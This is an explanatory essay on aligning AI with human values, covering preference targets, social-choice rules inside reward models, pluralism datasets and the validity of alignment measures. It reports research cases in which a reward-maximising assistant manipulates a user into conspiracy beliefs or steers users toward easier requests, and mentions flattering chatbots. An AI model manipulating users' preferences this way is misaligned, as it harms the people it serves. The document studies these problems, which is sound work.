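
"Aligned with what the user wants" can therefore mean several things. Gabriel's paper lists six possible targets for an AI system. Suppose a furious employee types, "Write my resignation email and blame Tom for losing the client." She knows Tom did nothing wrong, but blaming him would protect her reputation. She has forgotten that staff receive a bonus in three weeks. She has debts and no other job. Whenever the assistant has offered her an angry email and a calm one, she has sent the calm one.

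| Target | What the assistant does, in Gabriel's terms | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I instruct it to do | "I resign. I blame Tom for losing the client." |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | A fierce, well-argued email that makes the case against Tom |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour reveals I prefer | The same case in a calm tone |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A draft to send after the bonus arrives, still blaming Tom |
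| Interests | What is best for me, objectively speaking | Advice to stay until she finds another job |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | Help with resigning, but no accusation against Tom |

Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to a person's instructions, intentions, behaviour or interests. Following instructions literally can produce a result nobody wanted, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions may be misinformed or malicious. Many different preferences could explain the same behaviour, and behaviour doesn't show what people would want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies. Acting in a person's interest guards against self-harm, but stealing or blaming someone else may also be in that person's interest.

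Gabriel favours values, or principles drawn from them, partly because principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant following it would let the employee resign tonight but wouldn't accuse Tom. He acknowledges that this leaves open which principles to use and who may choose them.

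Training on user feedback aims to satisfy revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that these are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor conditions. In the example, satisfying revealed preferences improves the tone of the email but does not help Tom.

### Preferences that change

All six targets become harder to apply when the person changes over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must then either break its commitment to her earlier request or overrule her current one.

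They model such cases by making the reward for each action depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure has a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a believer, after which each exposure has a reward of +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

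Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible changes of mind. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied, on average, than the original one, an AI that plans far enough ahead does best under this standard by causing the change. This is one of eight standards they compare.

| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
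| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the AI little to do |
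| Myopic | The person's now, with no regard for later | Favours clickbait, which pleases at once |
| Privileged | One version singled out as correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person that could arise, compared with having no AI | Often permits only inaction |

Another example, which they adapt from Parfit, shows that deferring to the person as they initially were isn't safe either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant helps him become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek wanted it.

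Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training resembles the final standard, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The same applies to real-world feedback when a user gives a single rating at the end of a long chat, since the chat has already influenced the user by then. Ratings at every turn are closer to the real-time standard, under which the AI would convert Bob.

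These are toy examples, and flaws in eight standards don't prove that every standard must fail. But they do show that mathematics alone can't settle which standard to use. Suppose Bob's numbers described a man who dreads learning to read music and later loves it. The sums would be the same, but most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. The cases differ in whether the influence was legitimate, and a record of his satisfaction wouldn't show that. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to handle changing preferences.

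### From preferences to standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw these difficulties together into a case against what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. They divide it into four theses:

1. People's behaviour can be modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard.
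3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking mathematics homework, where people usually know how to trade one value against another and a single score can represent the result. But if an assistant serves someone across many tasks over a long time and optimizes for reward across all of them, it gets more reward by steering the user towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

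Informed preferences help when a person's wants change because they have learned something, but not when the person drifts or deliberately takes up a new way of life, since then neither the old wants nor the new ones are better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore replace the third thesis with the ideal of a good assistant. It wouldn't claim certainty about what a person wants, or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and could refuse to help.

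They think existing training already works somewhat like this. Annotators who rate a response for helpfulness or truthfulness are judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves, so their "preferences" are data about the standard. This is a fair description of InstructGPT's contractors, who followed written guidelines.

The defence doesn't apply to hearts and thumbs, because users who tap them have no guidelines and needn't have any standard in mind. Replacing annotators with users may bring a model closer to what people want but remove the guidelines on how an assistant ought to behave. Written complaints fall in between. Some appeal to a standard of accuracy that anyone can check, such as "That's not what the contract says", and others express a taste, such as "make it funnier".

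A person may prefer, all things considered, an assistant that is honest even when honesty hurts. This is a preference like any other, so a defender of preferences can still use the word for what matters. But to find out whether people have this preference, a developer would have to ask them how an assistant should behave in general, and the result would look much like a standard for assistants.

Later papers mostly accept the criticism of preferences but disagree about what should follow from it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current training methods still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even within frameworks meant to respect differences between people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) stresses that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. A system that satisfies every expressed preference may be respecting its users'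 agency or shaping what they want, and we can't tell which from their satisfaction alone.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) disagrees more directly with Zhi-Xuan's team, who want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. It argues that preferences can be coherent, and legitimate in their own setting, and still do great damage to society, and that negotiators who hold such preferences may write them into the agreement. It proposes a floor of non-negotiable objectives, set before any bargaining, and concedes that this would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually have. A floor would protect Tom even if every user of the assistant were willing to blame him. But people also disagree about what the floor should include, and those whose preferences it excludes will want to know who chose its objectives.

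## From many users to one standard

Premise 4 equates the sum of users' preferences with what humans value. But users want different things, so adding up their preferences requires a rule. A developer who pools everyone's feedback to train one model has already chosen one, usually without noticing.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified that rule as Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. The rewards rank answers this way when a developer samples pairs of answers evenly and fits one reward per answer to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging.

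Suppose 100 users rank three answers to the same prompt.

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A beats B and C in majority contests, because 60 users prefer it to both. But B has the highest Borda score, with 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points to A's 60 × 2 = 120 and C's 40 × 1 = 40.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same order. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. The averages for A and C are 60% and 20%. With C's reward set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model therefore predicts that 58% of users would choose B over A, although 60% actually choose A.

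B's victory is defensible because nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda favours widely acceptable answers. Critics complain that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Everyone ranks C below B, so C could never have won, yet its presence changed the winner. The language model that writes the candidate answers may write the same one several times in slightly different words, and each copy counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer still has to decide which answers count as similar.

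The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set independently for each answer. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, so they can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that training follows majority preferences if only one evaluator compares each pair of answers, so that the data contain no split votes. Many developers remove split votes by keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair. The rewards then rank answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts A first.

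A reward model trained on hearts uses another rule, ranking answers by the share of readers who would tap the heart. Under this rule, the leading answer can change even when users' rankings stay the same. For example, 60 of 100 users might prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. If everyone taps only for their favourite, A leads by 60 taps to 40. If the 60 who prefer A also like B enough to tap for it, B leads by 100 to 60.

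### How strongly people care

Neither majority voting nor Borda measures how strongly users prefer one option to another. The 60 users may barely notice the difference between A and B, while A may be useless to the other 40.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading about the grant lowers the welfare of each of the well-off 80% by one unit and raises the welfare of each of the other 20% by 50. Mentioning it then raises average welfare by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but 80% of users would vote against it.

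The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the right order when people's judgments scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition fails here because the grant matters far more to some students than to others. The researchers also warn that the opposite mistake, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

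Richer feedback can reveal some of the disagreement among users. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but two can. They also report that the time people take to choose is informative. A chatbot company sees the same users many times, so it could collect such data more easily than a developer who buys single judgments.

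Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is a further problem. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him as saying that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

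A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to offer a way round this. Suppose that each person and a social planner all maximise expected utility when choosing between risky options, and that the planner always follows a unanimous preference. The planner's ranking must then match a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. As the philosopher Jake Nebel notes in an online discussion, the sum represents the social ranking only "given a suitable choice of utility function for each person".

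The choice changes the result in the grant example. Multiplying every well-off student's utilities by 20 would leave all their choices the same, including choices between gambles, but the average effect of mentioning the grant would fall from +9.2 to 10 − 16 = −6. Nebel mentions John Broome's view that we compare people's utilities when we judge whose benefit counts for more. Most people would judge that the chance to afford college matters more than having to skip a paragraph. That ethical judgment is sensible, but the developer has to put it into the calculation.

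Giving every vote the same weight is also a judgment. So is averaging ratings, because it treats scores as comparable even though one user's 70 out of 100 may be another's 50. Some of the theory that Halpern and colleagues survey assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much more an answer can matter to the student who needs the grant than to other users.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

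Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings has every property one might want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions:

- The rule works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
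- Nobody's preferences prevail in every case.

With three or more options, no rule that always produces a complete and consistent social ranking satisfies all four conditions. Borda breaks the third, as C's influence on the contest between A and B shows. Majority voting satisfies the third but may not produce a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, of whom 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Three standard rules produce different winners. C wins under Borda. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority.

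*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to preference training and concludes that any rule meeting the other conditions must give all authority to a single person. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out fair aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that in practice one should relax the third condition, which leaves many usable rules. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising way around the theorem is to allow comparisons of well-being between people, because the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings.

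The first condition is also demanding. If users disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. Users also agree unanimously on some things. For example, all 100 prefer B to C.

The theorem therefore poses a limited but real problem for premise 4. Where users disagree, "the sum of users' preferences" could refer to several different totals, and choosing one requires a reason.

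### Who gets counted

Conitzer and colleagues begin with the "stakeholder population", everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals that would need someone to speak for them. User feedback comes from a much smaller group. Most users never react, those who do are not typical, and people who don't use the chatbot leave no feedback. For example, the employee's colleague Tom can't rate the email that blames him for losing a client.

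In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters which people give feedback. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Each participant described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

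Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating each quality's importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, and their ratings of that quality's importance averaged 54 with a wide spread. The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA-7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of these differences may be noise, because random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and some may reflect what people talked about. But individuals still disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

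Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. In the American sample, panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population better on average than those chosen by representative panels of 100, but left non-white participants worse off.

No model had majority support. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. PRISM's participants were paid crowdworkers, mostly Western and educated, and the researchers asked the models to keep their answers to 50 words. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset with about 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil, criticises PRISM for its Western bias and lack of diversity in values.

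Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used larger and more representative samples, surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday chatbot requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For most requests, participants could choose an ordinary answer from a Llama model, a balanced answer, or one that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate model for each country would still leave many people with answers they didn't want.

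The 21 language models they tested varied much less. In English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of participants' scores. Four answers from the same model often included no traditional option, which limits what people can express by voting. In the researchers' comparison, someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, can't express that by choosing between an apple and a banana. Thumbs and hearts have the same limit, although users can type a complaint asking for what is missing.

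As a simple remedy, the team asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices from these sets could learn any of the four leanings. They usually won 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model on the leaning in question, while models trained on ordinarily sampled answers won about half. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from more varied options, but not that users would be happier with the model.

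Another way to include silent groups is to predict what they would say. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how people in different countries would answer survey questions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the model's error was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for groups defined by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Errors about different groups can cancel out in a national average, so a prediction may look accurate for Brazil as a whole but misrepresent many Brazilians.

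### When the majority wants something unjust

Even if a developer counts everyone and can compare how strongly they care, a majority might still want something unjust. Suppose that in a country of a million people, 990,000 enjoy hearing a chatbot describe a small religious minority as dishonest. Each of them gains one unit of welfare, and each of the 10,000 members of the minority loses 50. The gains total 990,000 and the losses 500,000. Measuring how strongly people care helped the student who needed a grant, but here it favours the insult, because enough small pleasures outweigh a serious harm to a few.

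One response is to leave some preferences out of the count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. He imagined people who don't swim but want their town to build a pool instead of a theatre because they admire athletes. Counting their preference favours the swimmers for being admired as well as for wanting to swim, which Dworkin regarded as a form of double counting. Counting external preferences likewise puts members of a despised minority at a disadvantage because of what others think of them.

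The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice when each person has one vote. Dworkin's filter also removes generous preferences, such as a rich student's wish that poorer students hear about the Pell Grant. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. Someone who asks for an answer free of "their propaganda" may be expressing a taste in reading, a view about a group, or both.

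*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows a problem that can arise when people have preferences about what others do. Suppose Mr A doesn't want to read a book, but would read it to keep it from Ms B. Ms B wants to read it, but would be even happier if he had to read it instead. If each decides what they read, she reads the book and he doesn't, yet both would prefer the reverse. So a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can't also guarantee people control over their own reading.

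Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, but keeps the generous wishes that Dworkin's filter would discard. His rule would remove the insult if people enjoy it out of malice. If they wrongly believe that the minority is dishonest, informing them might change what they want. The developer has to decide which is the case and what counts as malice.

Users can't settle this by another vote, because the 99% could declare their own preference acceptable. The filter needs a standard that isn't a count of preferences, such as a right to equal respect. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard, and calls for a procedure that can tell legitimate differences from preventable harm. Premise 4 therefore fails as stated. A defender could revise it to say that human values are the sum of acceptable preferences,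 but would then have to justify "acceptable" on grounds other than the feedback.

Defenders of counting all feedback can fairly reply that a filter gives power to whoever runs it. Conitzer and colleagues worry that a developer allowed to correct feedback for bias could use that power to remove inconvenient opinions. Kirk and colleagues also ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. They mention that people who want an "anti-woke" chatbot that argues with them are in conflict with people who want a neutral one. Few would equate wanting an "anti-woke" chatbot with malice, but a developer might still be tempted to exclude that preference. This is a good reason to keep such filters narrow and public, but counting all feedback also harms some people.

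### What happens to a minority's objection

Several proposals try to improve on a single pooled reward. They differ most in how they treat a minority that objects to what the majority wants.

| Approach | What happens to the objection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | The people who object get a different answer | Doesn't protect people outside the conversation |
| Several models or viewpoints | The minority's view appears beside the majority's, or in a model of its own | Somebody has to choose the groups |
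| Deliberation and public constitutions | The majority hears the reasons and may change its mind | May leave the most divisive questions unanswered |
| An explicit voting rule | It counts as much as a published rule allows | The rule can't judge whether the objection is just |
| Agreement on fair principles | It can override the majority if a shared principle supports it | People may not agree on the principles |

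Personalisation solves the original example completely, since the 60 users who prefer A get A and the other 40 get B. It works well for differences in length, tone or humour. But it would also give the man who wants to read his partner's messages instructions for doing so, and give each side of a religious quarrel insults to use against the other. Halpern and colleagues note that some people have called for limits on personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

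A less individual approach keeps several views within one system. The model can show a range of answers, or choose among them at random in proportion to their support. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a proportional method. If 60 users prefer A and 40 prefer B, strict proportionality would mean answering with A 60% of the time and B 40%. This is fair over many conversations, although a particular user may get the answer they like least. It is also unsuitable for the insult, which the minority would still hear 99% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that when the electorate is divided into groups, the faults of the voting rule can reappear within each one. Someone also has to choose the groups. A dataset listed in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts Americans into four groups by political party and by whether they regularly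 take part in religious life, which would hide any disagreement between rich and poor.

Siththaranjan's team tried giving objections extra weight. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when judgments in the training data conflict. They trained it on Anthropic's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, mixed together without marking which were which, and then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the range. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best version of the team's model. That version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The disagreement in this experiment was between two sets of instructions. If the method were applied to disagreement between people, it would give a small group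 something close to a veto. This would protect the religious minority from insults, but it would also let a few people who reject evolution keep it out of biology answers.

In deliberation, people treat an objection as a reason that might persuade others. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting constitution. They favoured principles with support across different groups of opinion, which prevented one large group from dictating the constitution. But this excluded principles that divided the groups, so the constitution was least informative on the issues where people disagreed most. The Habermas machine uses a language model to draft a group's common position, collects criticisms from the members and then revises the draft. A thumbs-down can't contribute to this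 process unless the user explains it. People outside the group still depend on a member to raise their concerns.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a published rule combines the rankings before training begins. In another, a model learns how people with different characteristics rate answers, predicts the ratings of a representative sample, and combines the predictions. The second design could correct for some users reacting more than others, if the predictions are accurate.

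The choice of rule also determines how much an objector can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose three people's honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whatever the first person reports, so exaggerating has no effect, but neither does a sincere objection, however strong.

Rules that follow majority preferences can serve a minority especially badly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a rule that always gives the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one, and chooses at random among answers when majority preferences form a cycle. In the original example, this rule would always give A, which 40 users rank last, whereas Borda would give those users their favourite. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a training method based on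 this rule has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility when the votes are pairwise comparisons. It also says that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for alignment with a mixed population.

An objection has the most force when the standard is agreement on fair principles, because it can succeed even with few votes. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, and considers three ways to do it. The first is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and the third is to use voting and deliberation. Under the second approach, someone who didn't know whether she would be rich or poor would probably want the admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, and no one who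 might belong to the religious minority would readily accept a chatbot that insults it.

People may be unable to reach such an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that they can still negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes, and that an agreement can be fair if it compensates those it harms. This reply is more convincing for people with some bargaining power than for people the others can ignore. User feedback would still be useful under agreed principles, because the differences between many acceptable answers matter only to the person reading them. A principle could require the admissions chatbot to tell students that the grant exists, while the chatbot learned from their reactions how briefly to explain it.

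## How alignment with human values could be measured

Even if people agreed on fair principles for an assistant, a developer would still have to test whether a model follows them. There is no correct answer to check a score against, and hearts, Arena votes and checklist results each measure something narrower than human values. Psychologists had the same problem measuring anxiety and intelligence, and in the 1950s they worked out how to judge a measure without a correct answer.

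### Agreement and difference

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after. In their hypothetical example, a test's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failure too. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety test, but hardly at all with career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

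Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. To check for this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, measure several qualities by several methods and compare all the correlations. Two different measures of honesty should agree, and they should agree more closely than a measure of honesty and a measure of courtesy do, even when those two use the same method. In a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings probably reflected how much classmates liked each child.

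Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems. One of their examples is software that American health providers use to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted future costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were much lower than those of white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another measure is falsely reassuring if nobody has validated that measure either.

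Language model benchmarks often lack evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Definitions are less common in papers on values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 79% of the alignment papers it reviewed neither defined nor described "values", and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score answers from 0 to 100 on the question "how well aligned is the model's answer with human values". The prompt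 labels the ends of the scale "totally misaligned" and "totally aligned" but does not define human values, so the score depends on the judge's interpretation of them.

### Five candidate measures

A developer who wanted a better measure than such a prompt could choose from at least five kinds of evidence, each based on the values of different people.

| Measure | What the developer records | Whose values it assumes |
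|---|---|---|
| Match with surveys | How close a model's answers to a questionnaire are to people's answers | The surveyed population's, as they stood at the time |
| Conformity to a specification | How often responses follow a written set of rules or values | Those of whoever wrote or approved the text |
| Panel judgments | How often a model's moral verdicts match those of experts or members of the public | The panel's |
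| Delayed judgment | What users think of a response once they have had time to reflect | Each user's own, at the later date |
| Effects on lives | Changes in things such as debt, health or friendship | Those of whoever chose which effects to count |

Surveys are the easiest to use because the human answers already exist. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys on subjects such as trust, God and abortion, and placed the models on a map of cultural values with 88 countries. All ten models that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side of the map, which supports earlier findings that models lean Western. Their exact positions were much less reliable. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model by as much as 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries.

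For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences the survey was supposed to detect. This is a strict test, since 12 models with nearly identical values would also produce a high ratio. Even a low ratio wouldn't make the survey valid, because the instructions told each model that it was a human being. Its answers may be guesses about people that give little evidence of how it would treat them.

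Models also fill in questionnaires differently from people. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" will usually disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues compared the answers of 56 models and human respondents on 29 psychological questionnaires. Scores on such opposed statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, which suggests that models tend to agree or disagree regardless of a statement's content. This bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found almost the same pattern in opposed statements without negation, so difficulty with the word "not" doesn't explain it.

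Researchers can use a specification to test the model's responses instead of its descriptions of itself. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), human readers rated how strongly responses emphasised various values on a six-point scale. When the researchers steered a model towards two chosen values, ratings for those values rose by 0.19 points, while ratings for other values stayed about the same. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske ask for, although the change is small. But a response can follow the text of a specification and still conflict with the values behind it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that answers a teacher's email. When a student asks for more time after a family emergency, the assistant refuses because the teacher has always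 refused such requests, although the teacher would have made an exception in this case.

Panels can judge exceptions case by case. Reddit readers served as the panel when Cheng's team tested whether models side with people who are in the wrong. But a panel's verdict may need validating as much as the model's. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" because he straightened a blotter on the desk. They see no reason to treat such a rating as the standard for checking a written test. Panels of ordinary people can also share a prejudice. Even a model that learned to give the panel's verdicts might act differently when it has a task to do.

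Delayed judgment lets users decide for themselves, some time after a chat, how well the chatbot served them. In Liang's simulated shop, these later ratings distinguished two models that customers had rated almost equally right after the chat. The method fails when users still believe something false that the chatbot told them, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't in the conversation.

Users could also say directly whether a system shares their values. Hegemann's team wrote 13 statements for users to rate, such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes." Some concern whether the system understands the user's values, and others whether its actions reflect them. People who watched a self-driving car make a careful turn scored its actions about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who watched a risky turn. The two parts of the scale had correlations of 0.60 and 0.64 with trust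 in the system, which was also measured by questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske would ask whether the scale agrees at least as well with a different kind of evidence, such as what the system did when the user's values were at stake. A flattering chatbot might well seem to put itself in the user's shoes, and Hegemann and colleagues claim only to measure *perceived* alignment.

Evidence of effects on people's lives is the hardest to collect, but it can cover people who never used the model. In Cheng's experiments, people who had received agreeable advice apologised slightly less often. Randomisation shows that the advice caused this difference, but whether the difference was a loss depends on whether those people owed an apology. Debts and illnesses may also take years to appear, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to record something easier to measure, as the makers of the health software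 did with costs.

### The definition dilemma

The five measures will sometimes disagree, and choosing between them seems to require knowing what human values are. This leads to a dilemma with four premises:

- To certify that a score measures human values, one must be able to say what they are.
- Either a procedure defines them, or no definition is agreed.
- If a procedure defines them, the score can be exact, but the definition may be wrong.
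- If no definition is agreed, people can't agree on what a valid score should look like.

So no score can be certified as a measure of human values.

A government could define human values by a procedure, for example as whatever 1,000 randomly chosen citizens endorse after a weekend of debate. A developer could then measure alignment as precisely as the sample allows. But people could still sensibly ask whether the citizens endorsed the right things, and if the citizens could have been mistaken, "right" doesn't mean "endorsed by these citizens". In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar argument about definitions of "good".

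The developer could avoid the problem by claiming less. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reading a score as alignment with a specified population under specified conditions, rather than as a timeless measure of "human values". Such a score could accurately be labeled "agreement with this year's citizens' panel". The physicist Percy Bridgman went further and held that, strictly speaking, each measuring procedure defines its own concept. On his view, the five measures concern five different things and so can't contradict one another. Campbell and Fiske reject this because a single procedure can't show how much of a score comes from the quality being measured and how much from the method.

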